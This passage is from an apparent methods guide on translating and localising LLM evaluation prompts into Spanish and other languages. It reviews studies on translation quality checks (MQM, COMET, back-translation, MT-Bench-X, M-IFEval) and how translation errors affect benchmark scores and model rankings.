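Skorobogat and colleagues have a model translate an English passage into another language and back. Another model compares the two English texts using a version of MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a scheme that marks translation errors by location, type and severity. A minor error deducts 1 point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25, and a passage passes if it scores at least 80. Nobody has to write a reference translation, and the model that compares the texts only reads English.

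For seven languages, the share of passages that passed had a correlation of 0.94 with the models' ratings on LMArena. The correlation was −0.26 for INCLUDE, which uses locally sourced questions, and −0.09 for a translated set of competition mathematics. These figures come from only six entries, since each of the three models had one version that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. With six entries, 0.94 means the two rankings were identical except for one swap between neighbours. A random order would match at least that closely 6 times in 720. The −0.26 is much less informative because it is compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. The researchers present the correlations as a sign of direction, not as standalone tests.

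Translated mathematics tests look useless here, but they were the best predictor of preferences in the review by Wu and colleagues. The two studies used different mathematics tests, but the choice of models probably matters more. The review's 30 models ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and a much larger model is usually better at both mathematics and conversation. Skorobogat and colleagues compared models of similar strength to avoid this effect. A team choosing between two strong models is making a similar comparison, so it shouldn't rely on the review's high correlations.

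Round-trip translation can miss errors that disappear on the way back to English. For example, a model might translate the message to the unhappy friend with *usted*, the formal Spanish "you". A friend would find this oddly cold, but *usted* and the informal *tú* both come back as "you", so the English judge sees nothing wrong. The researchers tried 480 extra translations with idioms, ambiguous words and changes of tone, and the models ranked much as before. But that check also compared only English texts, so it can't show that the Spanish sounded natural.

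Issaka and colleagues score a model's translations from English against existing professional translations. They tested 14 models on nine multilingual tests. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, translation quality across 115 languages correlated at 0.94 with scores on a reading test. That test takes its passages from one of the translation collections the researchers used, which may have strengthened the link. The typical correlation was lower for INCLUDE (0.62) and for school mathematics (0.72). Some of the other correlations were based on as few as three languages.

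These correlations compare languages within one model. They suggest that if Phi-4 translates badly into a language, it probably also reads that language badly. They don't show that if one model translates better than another, it also gives better answers in Spanish. Issaka and colleagues recommend translation scores only as a first screen, which suits a developer who has to decide which of 100 languages need proper testing. The example team's two models might both translate into Spanish almost perfectly and still differ in how useful their advice is.

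### Which route suits which purpose

To compare responses across languages, a team should translate one set of prompts and keep the content the same in every language. If a prompt depends on one culture, it is best to change it in every language, including English. A prompt for a Thanksgiving toast, for instance, could become one for a toast at a family birthday dinner. Changing the prompt only in Spanish would leave the team comparing responses to two different requests.

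To choose a model for one country, a team should have people from that country write the prompts, ideally based on what the intended users ask. The swing between SEA-LION and Qwen2 is the best argument for this, though it comes from small models. Prompts written in Madrid are not local to Mexico City, even though both sets would be in Spanish. Translated prompts can still fill categories such as coding or arithmetic, where the country matters less.

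To track progress, a team should keep the same prompts from year to year, whether they are translated, localised or new. Rewriting even a few of them can change the scores, which can be mistaken for a change in the model. The set should also stay private, because translating a published English set doesn't make it new to the model. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that a model that has seen test questions in one language can gain an unfair advantage in another.

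The example team wants partly to compare languages and partly to serve Spanish speakers. If it can afford only one Spanish set, it should translate the English one, because a different win rate on new prompts could come from the prompts rather than the language. If B leads on the translated set, that would mean it also gives better responses to these requests in Spanish. To say that B is the better model for people in Spain, the team would need a second set of prompts written in Spain, with a separate win rate.

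## Translating a prompt set step by step

The example team can translate its 80 prompts using detailed instructions published by psychologists and survey researchers, who need their tests and questionnaires to work in several languages.

The *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017), from the International Test Commission, has 18 guidelines in six groups: preconditions, test development, confirmation, administration, scoring and interpretation, and documentation. The guidelines cover more than translation. For a prompt set, administration would include how the team collects responses, since a different sampling temperature in Spanish would spoil the comparison between languages. Scoring would include the reference answers and the raters' guidelines.

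Survey researchers often use TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). *Documenting Survey Translation* (Behr et al., 2020) describes how two people translate independently, then meet with a reviewer to reconcile their versions, and someone makes the final decisions before the pretest. In *Translation*, a survey handbook chapter, Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) give detailed instructions for each step and prefer this teamwork to back-translation, which researchers used to recommend.

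Not all survey advice suits prompts, because a survey question should be clear to everyone, while a prompt represents what a user might type. If the English request is deliberately vague or full of typos, a translator who tidies it up makes the Spanish version easier. The raters' guidelines resemble a questionnaire, so the survey advice applies to them directly. Mohler and colleagues cite surveys in four countries where inconsistent translations of "fair" on a self-rated health scale produced different patterns of answers.

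### Cleaning and marking the English prompts

GESIS's *Questionnaire translations in international studies*, guidance from a German social science institute, recommends thinking about translation while writing the source text. Two of the sample prompts need small changes for this reason. A Spanish translator has to choose a sex for the unhappy friend, so the English should say "his job" or "her job". "My sister's new husband" could mean that she had an earlier one, so the English should say "my sister has just got married", which is clear in both languages.

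The team should make these repairs before it collects any English responses. If the English study is already finished, the team needs to collect new responses and ratings for every prompt it changes.

The next step is to mark anything that translators must leave alone, such as code, quoted text and the numbers in a calculation. Short notes can also prevent misunderstandings, for example by explaining that "toast" in the sample prompts means a speech and "coats" means layers of paint. *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning* checked 1,030 training examples in this way before translating them and marked 66 as risky because of code, mixed languages or references to English-speaking culture.

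### Translating, reviewing and deciding

Mohler and colleagues advise new teams to have two translators each translate every question. Experienced teams can save money by dividing the questions between the translators, with some overlap. If the example's prompts come in eight categories of ten, each translator would get five from every category, plus a few that both translate. With an unfamiliar translator, it is worth checking the first 10% (here, eight prompts) before the rest are translated.

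Many teams instead have one person correct a machine translation, a method called post-editing. This is cheaper and catches many mistakes. When NVIDIA researchers had people check 1,319 machine-translated maths problems in Hindi, the checkers flagged about 10%. But post-editors see only one version, and Mohler and colleagues warn that people can fixate on the text in front of them instead of considering alternatives. Someone comparing two drafts can immediately see where the English allows more than one reading.

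At the review meeting, the translators and a reviewer go through the prompts one by one, and should expect to change many of them. Talking through the wording helps them notice phrases that are correct but unnatural. In one European Social Survey translation, "herbal remedies" became the local word for "phytotherapy". An independent assessor accepted it, although most people probably wouldn't have understood it.

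The reviewer should also check that the tone is consistent, but can't do this by searching and replacing words, because an English word like "government" may need different translations in different contexts. If the group can't agree, one person who knows the languages and the purpose of the study decides.

### The sample prompts in Spanish

The table shows the four sample prompts after this process, in a version for readers in Spain. It also includes a fifth prompt that asks for a rhyme. The team has changed some of the English prompts too, so that it can compare the two languages.

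| Prompt | Revised English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A friend of mine has just lost his job and has stopped answering calls. Write a short text message I could send him. | Un amigo mío acaba de perder el trabajo y ha dejado de contestar al teléfono. Escribe un mensaje corto que pueda mandarle. |
| Letter W, now S | Write a four-line poem about the sea in which every line begins with the letter S. | Escribe un poema de cuatro versos sobre el mar en el que todos los versos empiecen por la letra S. |
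| Paint | My bedroom is 4 metres by 5 metres with a 2.5-metre ceiling. The paint comes in 4-litre tins, and each litre covers 10 square metres. How many tins do I need for two coats on the walls? | Mi dormitorio mide 4 por 5 metros y el techo está a 2,5 metros de altura. La pintura viene en botes de 4 litros y cada litro cubre 10 metros cuadrados. ¿Cuántos botes necesito para dar dos manos a las paredes? |
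| Thanksgiving, now a birthday | Write a toast for my mother's birthday dinner. My sister has just got married, and her husband is joining us for the first time. | Escribe un brindis para la cena de cumpleaños de mi madre. Mi hermana acaba de casarse y es la primera vez que viene su marido. |
| Rhyme | Finish this rhyme for a birthday card: "Roses are red, violets are blue..." | Termina esta rima para una tarjeta de cumpleaños: «Hoy es un día especial...» |

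Unlike W, the letter S works in both languages, with *sea*, *salt* and *ships* in English and *sal*, *sol* and *sin* in Spanish. Any program that checks the poems has to skip the upside-down marks that open Spanish questions and exclamations, or it would reject a line that begins "¡Sal...".

An exact conversion of the paint prompt would give a room of 3.66 by 4.57 metres and make the calculation harder, so the team uses round metric numbers in both languages. The reference answer then has to change from three gallons to three tins. Because the number is still three, an outdated reference is easy to overlook, but a rater who relied on it might mark a correct "9 litres, so three tins" as wrong. A program that searches for "2.5" would also miss the Spanish "2,5".

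*Cuñado*, the ordinary Spanish word for brother-in-law, is also a joking name for a know-all in Spain. Using it for the sister's husband in the toast prompt could lead a model to write a different sort of toast.

The rhyme needs a new first line because few Spanish words rhyme with *azules* ("blue"). A line ending in *especial* has many rhymes, such as *genial* and *final*. Spanish verse also allows rhymes in which only the vowels match, so the raters' guidelines should specify whether these count.

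The paint prompt doesn't address the model directly. The other four do so informally, with *escribe* or *termina* rather than the formal *escriba* or *termine*. The team should choose one form for the whole set unless a prompt calls for the other. If the model's message to the friend uses the formal *usted*, raters in Spain should treat this as a fault. But friends use *usted* in parts of Colombia and *vos* in Argentina, so raters should come from the country the prompts are for.

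### Pretesting and documentation

For the pretest, the team can ask a few native speakers who haven't seen the English to explain the task in each prompt. It can then run both models on the Spanish prompts and look for failures caused by the translation. In *Marco-Bench-MIF*, Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used a similar check for their multilingual test set. One model answered the prompts, and a second attributed each failure to a weakness in the first model, a faulty prompt or faulty checking code. People then inspected the cases the second model flagged.

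The records should include both drafts, the final wording, the reason for each departure from the English, and the reference answer. They should also list any prompts the team dropped, as *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), a report on a Finnish model, does. The researchers translated IFEval, an English test of how well models follow instructions, but left out 31 of the 541 prompts because these required a response in another language and the model handled only English and Finnish. They gave results for the other 510.

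Later versions of the set need the same care. According to Mohler and colleagues, changes to the translation between rounds of the World Values Survey made it impossible to study trends in some countries.

### Constraints that fail in another script

IFEval's prompts contain conditions that a program can check, such as writing only in capitals or using no commas. Some of these conditions make no sense in other scripts. Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi, for example, have no capital letters, so a check for capitals can't measure whether a model follows instructions in those languages. A response written only in Japanese characters always passes if the program converts it to capitals and checks that nothing has changed, and always fails if the program looks for capital letters.

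A ban on commas still makes sense in Japanese, but the Japanese comma is a different character (、). A program that looks only for the English comma would pass a response full of Japanese ones. Word limits are harder to carry over because Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program that uses spaces to count words produces a meaningless number.

Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *M-IFEval*, rebuilt the test in French, Japanese and Spanish, with a native speaker in charge of each language. For Japanese, they removed the conditions on capital letters and word count, added one on character count, and kept the ban on commas. They also added conditions specific to each language and wrote new prompts with a model's help. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Qwen. The table gives the models' average success on some of the conditions.

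| Condition | Language | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Use ñ a given number of times | Spanish | 0% |
| Use no katakana, the script for most foreign words | Japanese | 14.3% |
| Use ü a given number of times | Spanish | 15.6% |
| Use no accents | French | 63.8% |
| Use no commas | All three and English | 90.2% |
| Include an exclamation with correct punctuation | Spanish | 96.9% |
| Include a question with correct punctuation | Spanish | 100% |

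Dussolle and colleagues contrast the ñ result with the high scores on English prompts such as "use the letter c at least 60 times". The comparison isn't quite fair, because hitting an exact number is harder than passing a minimum, and the ñ result comes from only four prompts. Still, all eight models failed all four, and a translation of IFEval would have missed this weakness.

The best model also changed with the language. GPT-4o came first in English, but OpenAI's o1 did best in Spanish and French, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in Japanese. In Spanish, o1 scored 92.7% and GPT-4o 89.8%, a difference of only four conditions out of 137. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may do much better.

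*Marco-Bench-MIF* covers far more languages, 30 in all, with 541 prompts in each. Zeng and colleagues started from Google Translate, had professional translators correct the result, and used language models to replace names, places and customs. They also adapted the conditions, but wrongly counted Greek among the scripts without capitals. Keywords often needed correction by hand. For example, if a prompt requires the word "sneaker" ten times, the translated keyword must be one that a response can repeat naturally.

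Localisation can also change how much a prompt requires. In one example, a story about a child's Thanksgiving becomes a story about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights. The Indian version requires the story to include the rituals of lighting lamps and sharing sweets, while the English version leaves the details to the writer.

Zeng and colleagues compared the localised prompts with plain machine translations in five languages. They claim in their abstract that machine translation lowers scores by 7–22%, but their detailed results are more modest. The differences were minimal in Arabic and Chinese. In Yoruba, a West African language with much less digital text, the models met every condition in 22.1% of the localised prompts and 19.8% of the machine-translated ones. The largest gap they highlight is 7.1 points, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Yoruba. Translators had also corrected the localised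 prompts, so the gain may come from fixing mistakes rather than from adapting the prompts to local customs.

### Universal Self-Improvement and T-RANK

A language model can produce several translations of the same text, and *Recovered in Translation* describes two automated ways to use them. In Universal Self-Improvement (USI), the model first writes, say, five translations at a temperature of 0.7, so that they differ. It then receives the original with all five translations and combines their best parts into one text. Its instructions are to check grammar, technical terms and spelling, and whether the translation is complete and keeps the idea of the question. With five candidates, this takes six calls to the model.

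T-RANK also starts with several candidates but has the model rank them. Because models tend to favour texts in certain positions, the ranking takes five rounds, and the candidates move one place along each time so that each appears once in every position. The model then looks at all five again and corrects the one with the best average rank. The whole process takes 11 calls. In a test on Ukrainian, some position bias remained: the candidate shown second got an average rank of 2.06 and the last one 3.93. The rotation should cancel much of this.

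For multiple-choice tests, the model has to translate each question together with its options. In one question, people worry that wine will ruin a bed and a blanket, and the reader has to say which escaped damage. "Bed" is neuter in Ukrainian and "blanket" is feminine, so the neuter verb form in an earlier translation revealed the answer. The new version prints all possible endings. Spanish has the same problem, since *manchado* ("stained") can describe a mattress (*el colchón*) but not a blanket (*la manta*). Separate translation can also change an option's meaning. In another Ukrainian test, the answer "Only I", with a Roman numeral, became "only me".

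Open prompts have no options, but for the same reason the team should translate each one together with its follow-up question, any text it refers to and its reference answer.

The researchers measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic metric, by comparing each translation with the source and a human reference. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini translating from English to Ukrainian on two standard collections. The last three methods each used five candidates.

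| Method | WMT24++ | FLORES |
|---|---|---|
| One translation | 0.827 | 0.937 |
| One translation, then a self-check | 0.821 | 0.937 |
| Highest-scored candidate | 0.844 | 0.943 |
| USI | 0.843 | 0.945 |
| T-RANK | 0.840 | 0.938 |

T-RANK is more expensive than USI but scored slightly lower. The paper's main comparison puts T-RANK ahead on WMT24++, with 0.845, but that is the only result for which T-RANK got candidates from five different instructions. When USI also got such candidates, it scored 0.849. The researchers still prefer T-RANK for complicated test questions because they saw it catch subtler errors, and they note that the test sets in the comparison contain mostly short texts.

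They also used the methods to translate multiple-choice tests into eight languages, including Ukrainian, Greek and Turkish. A Google model compared their version of MMLU with Global MMLU, a translation partly checked by humans. Counting ties as half a win, the new version won 74% of comparisons in Ukrainian, 70% in Romanian and 64% in Lithuanian. Four mid-sized models scored an average of 0.9 points higher on the new MMLU translations than on older ones, and 3.4 points higher on Winogrande, the test with the bed and blanket example.

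Higher scores don't prove that a translation is better, because models also score higher when a question gives away its answer. The new version of Winogrande removed such clues and scores still rose, so the old version must have had other faults, or clues that pointed to the wrong answer. In Bulgarian, the models scored 0.7–3.5 points lower on the automated translation of Winogrande than on the professional one, but 1.1–3.1 points higher on the automated translations of two other tests.

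None of these tests used open prompts like those in the example, and the researchers expect a single translation to be good enough in most cases for a language like Spanish. The team could still apply the idea with USI, which would take only 480 calls for all 80 prompts, and use the five candidates for each prompt as extra drafts at the review meeting.

### MT-Bench-X

MT-Bench-X, from 2024, is a typical case of machine translation with human correction. *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning* examined whether a multilingual model needs training examples in every language it will use. The team used DeepL, a translation service, to translate the 80 two-turn prompts of MT-Bench into German, French, Italian and Spanish. Including the English originals, the set has 400 prompts in five languages. The team also translated the reference answers and the instructions for the model judge.

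Fluent speakers then corrected the questions and references. They edited 31 cases in German, 36 in French, 37 in Spanish and 72 in Italian. Many of the German changes were minor. In Italian, DeepL had used plural pronouns to address the model. It had also translated variable names and commands in some programming tasks, which can stop the code from working.

Models trained on parallel examples in all five languages mostly scored higher across languages than models trained on only one, with GPT-4 as the judge. The largest gain was 0.99 points on the ten-point scale, over a model trained only on Italian examples.

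Human raters judged responses only in German. They compared a model trained on German examples with one trained on all five languages, and could call a tie, reject both responses or skip the question. The interface showed the two responses in random order. Raters preferred the five-language model in 62.8% of 242 cases. On the first turn, they agreed with one another 56% of the time (Fleiss' kappa 0.37) and with GPT-4 39% of the time. Both models did too badly on the maths, reasoning and coding prompts for a useful comparison.

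The human ratings therefore support the result in German but don't test the other translations. Italian, which needed about twice as many corrections as any other language, had no human ratings.

### MT-Bench-Hi

In *Benchmarking Hindi LLMs*, Kamath, Singla and colleagues (2025) translated some of the 200 prompts in MT-Bench-Hi and had others written from scratch. For science, maths, reasoning and coding, the NVIDIA team used Google's translation service and had people check the results. For writing, roleplay, humanities and extracting information from a text, specialists wrote new prompts about India.

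The specialists were five NVIDIA employees from different parts of India who spoke Hindi as a first or second language. For each new prompt, they saw an English original with its follow-up question, a model's response, and a model judge's score and reasons. They then wrote a similar pair of questions for an Indian setting, and developers reviewed half of the new prompts each week. One English prompt asks the model to speak as Elon Musk and explain why people should go to Mars. A Hindi prompt asks it to speak as the industrialist Ratan Tata and explain why India should invest in solar power. Another Hindi prompt asks for a story about a stopped clock in a Mumbai attic, then for the same story in sentences of exactly six words.

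This division makes sense because maths problems usually translate better than roleplays, but only the translated half allows a prompt-by-prompt comparison with English.

The team showed the writers a strong model's responses to help them write challenging prompts. This may lead writers to target the model's weaknesses, which would make the set harder for that model than for others. A team that does this should use a model it doesn't plan to test.

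Kamath and colleagues kept the English reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding, so the model judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had to compare a Hindi response with an English solution. This works when the answer is a number but less well when it is an explanation. No human raters judged the responses. GPT-4o gave the highest score, 8.79 out of 10, to an OpenAI model. The researchers warn that GPT-4o may favour a related model and that nobody can assume it judges Hindi well.

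## Checking a translated set and measuring the effect of errors

Even a careful team will make some mistakes in its Spanish prompts. Suppose a draft of the birthday prompt asks for *una tostada*, a slice of toast, instead of *un brindis*, and a draft of the paint prompt mentions *dos abrigos*, two overcoats, instead of *dos manos*. Both mistakes change the request, but some common checks would miss them.

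A program can find the most obvious faults. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) audited EU20, a set of five well-known English tests that DeepL translated into 20 European languages. In one of them, HellaSwag, models choose the most plausible continuation of a text. Of its 10,042 items, 327 had empty answer options in at least one language, apparently because DeepL mishandled options that were only sentence fragments. The German version also lacked 63 items.

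### Reading by native speakers

Someone has to read a translation to find faults in meaning or style. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026), three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, labelled samples from 12 Icelandic tests as valid, flawed or severely flawed. None of them found any valid items among 250 from the machine-translated HellaSwag. In WinoGrande, which people had translated and localised, they found no severely flawed items.

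Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced two Icelandic versions of ARC, a set of US school science questions. The readers called 20% of the items valid in one version and 55% in the other, so the name of the translation system alone is a poor guide to quality. The better version changed Louis Pasteur's name to Louis Guðmundsson. One question in the other version was just the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. In Belebele, a reading test that human experts had supposedly translated without machine help, the correct answer to one question was the country Turkey, but the Icelandic option was *kalkúnn*, the bird.

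The three readers knew which tests a machine had translated, which may have made them harsher. Their agreement varied widely, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.22 and 0.74. The study did not measure whether the flaws changed any model's score.

Native speakers can miss serious faults if they judge only fluency. Crowd workers gave an average fluency score of 2.68 out of 3 to 150 Icelandic questions from another test, which a model had written from Wikipedia articles, but Ingimundarson and colleagues found fewer than half the items in their own sample valid. In the example, a Spanish reader would probably notice the overcoats, but not a translation that asked for three coats of paint instead of two, so somebody has to compare the Spanish with the English.

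*MUBENCH* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made such a comparison for a test set that GPT-4o had translated into 61 languages. In each of nine languages, people used a 1-to-5 scale to rate GPT-4o's translations of 100 questions and OpenAI's human translations of the same questions. For preserving the meaning, GPT-4o averaged 4.71 and the human translators 4.74. For writing fully in the target language, GPT-4o averaged 4.75 and the human translators 4.73. The paper reports a significant difference only in Chinese, where GPT-4o scored lower on meaning (3.85 against 4.31), but its figures also show GPT-4o significantly ahead in Spanish (5.00 against 4.91).

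These results support using a strong model for a first draft in Spanish, but an average can hide a few ruined items. For 100 translations, the average is 4.72 whether 28 score 4 and the rest score 5, or seven score 1 and the rest score 5.

### Marking errors with MQM

People can also mark errors with MQM, the scheme that a model applied in the round-trip translation test. Its error types include mistranslation, omission and awkward phrasing. A major error changes the meaning or could mislead the reader, while a minor one leaves the meaning mostly intact. *Una tostada* and *dos abrigos* are major mistranslations, and a missing accent on *teléfono* is a minor spelling error.

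A translation with no MQM errors can still change the difficulty of a task, as a faithful translation of the letter W prompt would. Checkers should therefore also note whether the task is about as hard as the original.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, ACL 2026) applied a version of MQM to EU20. Professional translators and linguists marked errors in 225 items, 25 in each of nine languages, and found an average of about six per item. The average for all of EU20 is probably lower, because the researchers excluded very short items and more than a third of the sample came from HellaSwag. Each language had only one professional, so the researchers could not measure how closely two would agree.

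### Learned scores and model reviewers

Professional marking is slow, so the study also tested five automatic markers on the same items. A mark counted as a match if it overlapped a professional's mark by at least 80% of the shorter one's length. Recall (R) is the share of the professionals' marks that the automatic marker found, and precision (P) is the share of its own marks that matched. F1 combines the two:

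F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best marker, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had an F1 of 0.55 and a recall of 0.44, so it missed more than half the errors, though roughly three-quarters of its marks were correct. Its F1 ranged from 0.34 in French to 0.78 in Slovenian. The other four markers scored between 0.13 and 0.28. Some mismatches were disagreements about where an error began and ended, but GPT-5.2 also missed subtle changes of meaning.

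The EU20 audit had used three of the weaker error-marking models, counting an error when at least two of them found one. By that rule, 73% of ARC items and 66% of items from the knowledge test MMLU were free of errors, compared with 19% of HellaSwag items. The true error-free shares are probably lower, since none of the three models found more than 17% of the errors the professionals marked.

COMET, a model trained on human judgements of translations, gives each translation a single score instead of marking errors. Some versions need only the source and the translation, not a human reference. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, median COMET scores by language ranged from 0.97 to 0.98 for ARC and from 0.42 to 0.65 for HellaSwag, so both COMET and the model reviewers rated ARC the cleanest test and HellaSwag the worst.

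Longer translations tended to score lower. They may contain more errors, but *Recovered in Translation* warns that automatic quality estimates are also less reliable for longer texts. Comparing scores only between prompts of similar type and length is safer. COMET also scored DeepL's translation of MMLU above the partly human-edited Global MMLU in all five languages compared, and the researchers suspect that DeepL's phrasing suits the metric. A higher score is therefore weak evidence of a better translation.

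A model reviewer can be too strict in one language and too lenient in another. In *MUBENCH*, GPT-4o was stricter than people in most of the 15 languages where both scored the translations. But when they scored whether the text was fully in the target language, people gave Japanese the lowest average of any language (3.62), while GPT-4o gave it the highest (4.01). The Japanese raters may have been unusually strict, but the example team shouldn't use a model's scores to decide which prompts need no human check.

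### Back-translation

Back-translation lets people check a translation into a language they can't read, but it can hide mistranslations as well as the choice between *usted* and *tú*. If a drinking toast is mistranslated as *una tostada* (toasted bread), it still comes back into English as "a toast". Two coats of paint mistranslated as *dos abrigos* (the garments) also come back as "two coats". The correct *dos manos* might come back as "two hands", which looks like a mistake.

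Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) relied on back-translation for much of their quality control in *Lost in Translation*. They built a test for model judges that compare answers about images, and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to translate it from English into 24 languages. One person read about 200 examples translated back into English, roughly eight per language, and rated 55.7% perfect, 43.8% good and 0.5% bad.

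A native speaker then checked 300 Bengali examples and found 73% perfect, 27% good and none bad. This is good evidence for the quality of the Bengali translation, but little evidence about the Kazakh one, on which most of the judges had their lowest accuracy. Without a check by a Kazakh reader, it is hard to tell how much of that low accuracy came from the judges and how much from the translation.

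Back-translation is better at catching gross failures. In a sample of 228 Chinese MMLU questions, *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (Lin, Liu and Li, 2026) found two whose English counterparts were entirely different questions. The back-translations of these two shared almost no wording with the English, so a simple overlap score caught both.

### How much errors lower scores

To estimate what errors cost, Thellmann and colleagues tested eight models on MMLU, ARC and a set of school maths problems. The data covered 651 translated items and 4,993 answers. They used this regression, which predicts the chance that a model answers a translated item correctly:

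Pr(correct) = σ(β₁T + β₂S + β₃E + C)

T is 1 if an automatic marker found at least one translation error, S is 1 if the English item had a fault, and E is 1 if the same model answered the English item correctly. C contains a separate adjustment for each language, test and model. The function σ turns the total into a probability.

Each control rules out another explanation for a wrong answer. Difficult items may have more translation errors and also be ones that more models get wrong, so E accounts for whether the model could solve the item in English. S accounts for faults in the original item that a good translation would preserve, such as an ARC question with "terrestrial plants" instead of "planets". The adjustments in C allow for languages that DeepL translates badly and in which the models are also less proficient.

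The table shows how many percentage points lower accuracy was on items with a marked error, with 95% intervals from a bootstrap over items.

| Source of the error marks | All answers | Only items the model solved in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 (3.1–10.6) | 9.0 (4.9–13.4) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.7 (3.2–10.4) | 9.6 (5.5–14.1) |
| Llama 4 | 7.5 (2.7–12.5) | 10.7 (4.9–16.6) |
| Mistral Large | 5.6 (1.7–9.5) | 6.1 (1.9–10.3) |
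| A version of COMET that marks errors | 4.6 (0.0–9.1) | 6.2 (1.6–10.9) |

With the four language models as markers, the drop was 6–8 points overall and 6–11 points on items solved in English. Leaving out S changed these estimates by only about 0.2–0.5 points.

Not every item had an error, so the effect on a whole test is smaller. GPT-5.2 marked errors in 63% of the cases, and each of these had a 6.76-point lower chance of a correct answer:

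63% × 6.76 points = 4.3 points

The eight models answered 73% of the English items correctly and 59% of the translated ones. Marked errors explain an estimated 4.3 points of this 14-point gap, which is less than a third. The rest could come from weaker skills in the other languages or from errors that GPT-5.2 missed. The 4.3-point estimate is rough, because when the study predicts each model's score if no item had a marked error, the predicted gain is only 2.0–2.5 points with GPT-5.2's marks.

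The result is also only a correlation, because nobody added or removed errors to measure their effect. Two items that a model solves in English can still differ in difficulty, and the harder one may also be more likely to contain an error. Testing the same models on the faulty and corrected versions of each item would be more convincing.

All three tests have fixed answers, which makes some translation errors especially harmful. In a Danish maths problem, 2 miles became 3 kilometres. In a Slovenian question, two different answer options became identical. A model can reason correctly about such a question and still lose the point, because the scoring program checks its response against the English answer.

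### Why the rankings hardly moved

Thellmann and colleagues predicted how eight models would score if the translations had no errors. The models' ranking stayed almost exactly the same, with a Spearman correlation above 0.999. They conclude that translation errors lower every model's score by a similar amount.

However, the regression largely assumes this conclusion. It has a single β₁ for all eight models, so removing the errors has to raise their scores by similar amounts. With GPT-5.2's marks, the gains ranged from 1.95 points for Gemma 3 to 2.45 for Phi-4. Such a small difference can only reorder models that were almost tied. The regression can't show whether one model is much better than the others at guessing what a faulty question meant.

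Laskar and colleagues ran a more direct test by repeating part of their evaluation with two weaker translators. The best open judge's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.4% with one and 58.1% with the other, but the ranking of the judges did not change. All of these judges were Qwen3-VL models, so the result doesn't show whether poor translations hurt some developers' models more than others.

### Translationese

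A translation can be accurate and still sound translated. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) traces the term for this, translationese, to a 1986 study by Gellerstam. Simple programs can distinguish translated from original text and even identify the source language.

Translationese can make a test easier or harder. Wording that stays close to English may be easier for a model trained mostly on English, and a translation can reveal the answer, as the gendered endings in WinoGrande did. But odd phrasing can also make a question harder to interpret.

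Lin and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre of tests in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Translators had worked on the two sentences separately, so the translations shared fewer words than the English originals. If one translator writes *bici* for "bike" and another writes *bicicleta*, the overlap disappears although the meaning is the same. Models that rely on shared words then respond to the translators' choices instead of the meaning.

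The effect may also differ between models. Lin and colleagues found that DeepSeek's chat model and Qwen-Max, both developed in China, scored 8 and 13 points lower on translated MMLU questions than on questions from Chinese exams. Three OpenAI models scored about the same on both sets. The two sets cover different subjects, so translationese may not be the cause, but the result is a reason not to assume that translation affects every model equally.

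In another experiment, a language model reworded questions that had been translated into Chinese to make them sound more natural, without changing their content. Scores changed by about 10 points on the questions with the most traces of English, but by less than 2 points on those with few. The example team should therefore rewrite its most awkward Spanish sentences first.

### What this means for open prompts

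The 6–8 points don't apply to a win rate. In the example, both models and all the raters see the same Spanish prompt, and there is no English answer key to score against. If the prompt asks for *una tostada*, raters can still say which response is better. But they are judging a different request from the English one, so the prompt no longer helps the team compare the two languages.

Errors distort a comparison most when they favour one model. Suppose errors ruin 8 of the 80 prompts, and B would win 60% of the other 72. If both models are equally likely to win on each ruined prompt, B's expected win rate is (72 × 0.60 + 4) / 80 = 59%, only one point below 60%. If B wins all eight because it is better at guessing what the user meant, the rate is 64%. If it loses all eight, the rate is 54%.

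Translation errors affect absolute ratings more than comparisons between models. If a confusing prompt leads both models to write unacceptable responses, their Spanish acceptance rates will fall even if neither model is worse at Spanish.

Even a flawlessly translated set doesn't measure how well models would handle local requests. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared how 29 models ranked on translated MMLU and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The rankings matched best for exam questions on common school subjects, where about 95% of model pairs were in the same order, compared with about 75% for facts about Sweden. The Swedish test was also the only one with open answers, so either its subject or its format could explain the weaker match.

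### An order of checks for a small team

For 80 prompts, the team can start with the cheapest checks and still have a person read everything:

1. Use a program to look for empty or repeated text and to compare numbers, names and code with the English.
2. Run the pretest with native speakers who haven't seen the English.
3. Have a bilingual person who didn't translate the prompts compare each one with the English, mark major and minor errors, and note changes in difficulty. At three minutes per prompt, this takes four hours. The reference answers and raters' guidelines need the same check.
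4. Ask a language model to mark errors as well, and let a person decide which marks are right. Back-translation can help when nobody on the team reads the language. COMET is more useful for choosing what to read first in a set of thousands.
5. Correct the prompts and read the changed ones again before collecting any responses.
6. After the ratings are in, recalculate B's win rate without the prompts whose translation still seems doubtful.

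If the team can do only one human check, it should choose the bilingual comparison, because that can catch errors of meaning as well as unnatural Spanish.

A second bilingual reader, working independently, would help the team estimate how many errors remain. Suppose the first reader finds eight major errors and the second finds six, including four that the first also found. The second reader caught half of the first reader's errors, so six is probably about half the total, which suggests about 12 errors. Together the readers found ten, leaving about two. The true total is probably higher, because both readers are likely to notice the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones.

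## Comparing human ratings across languages

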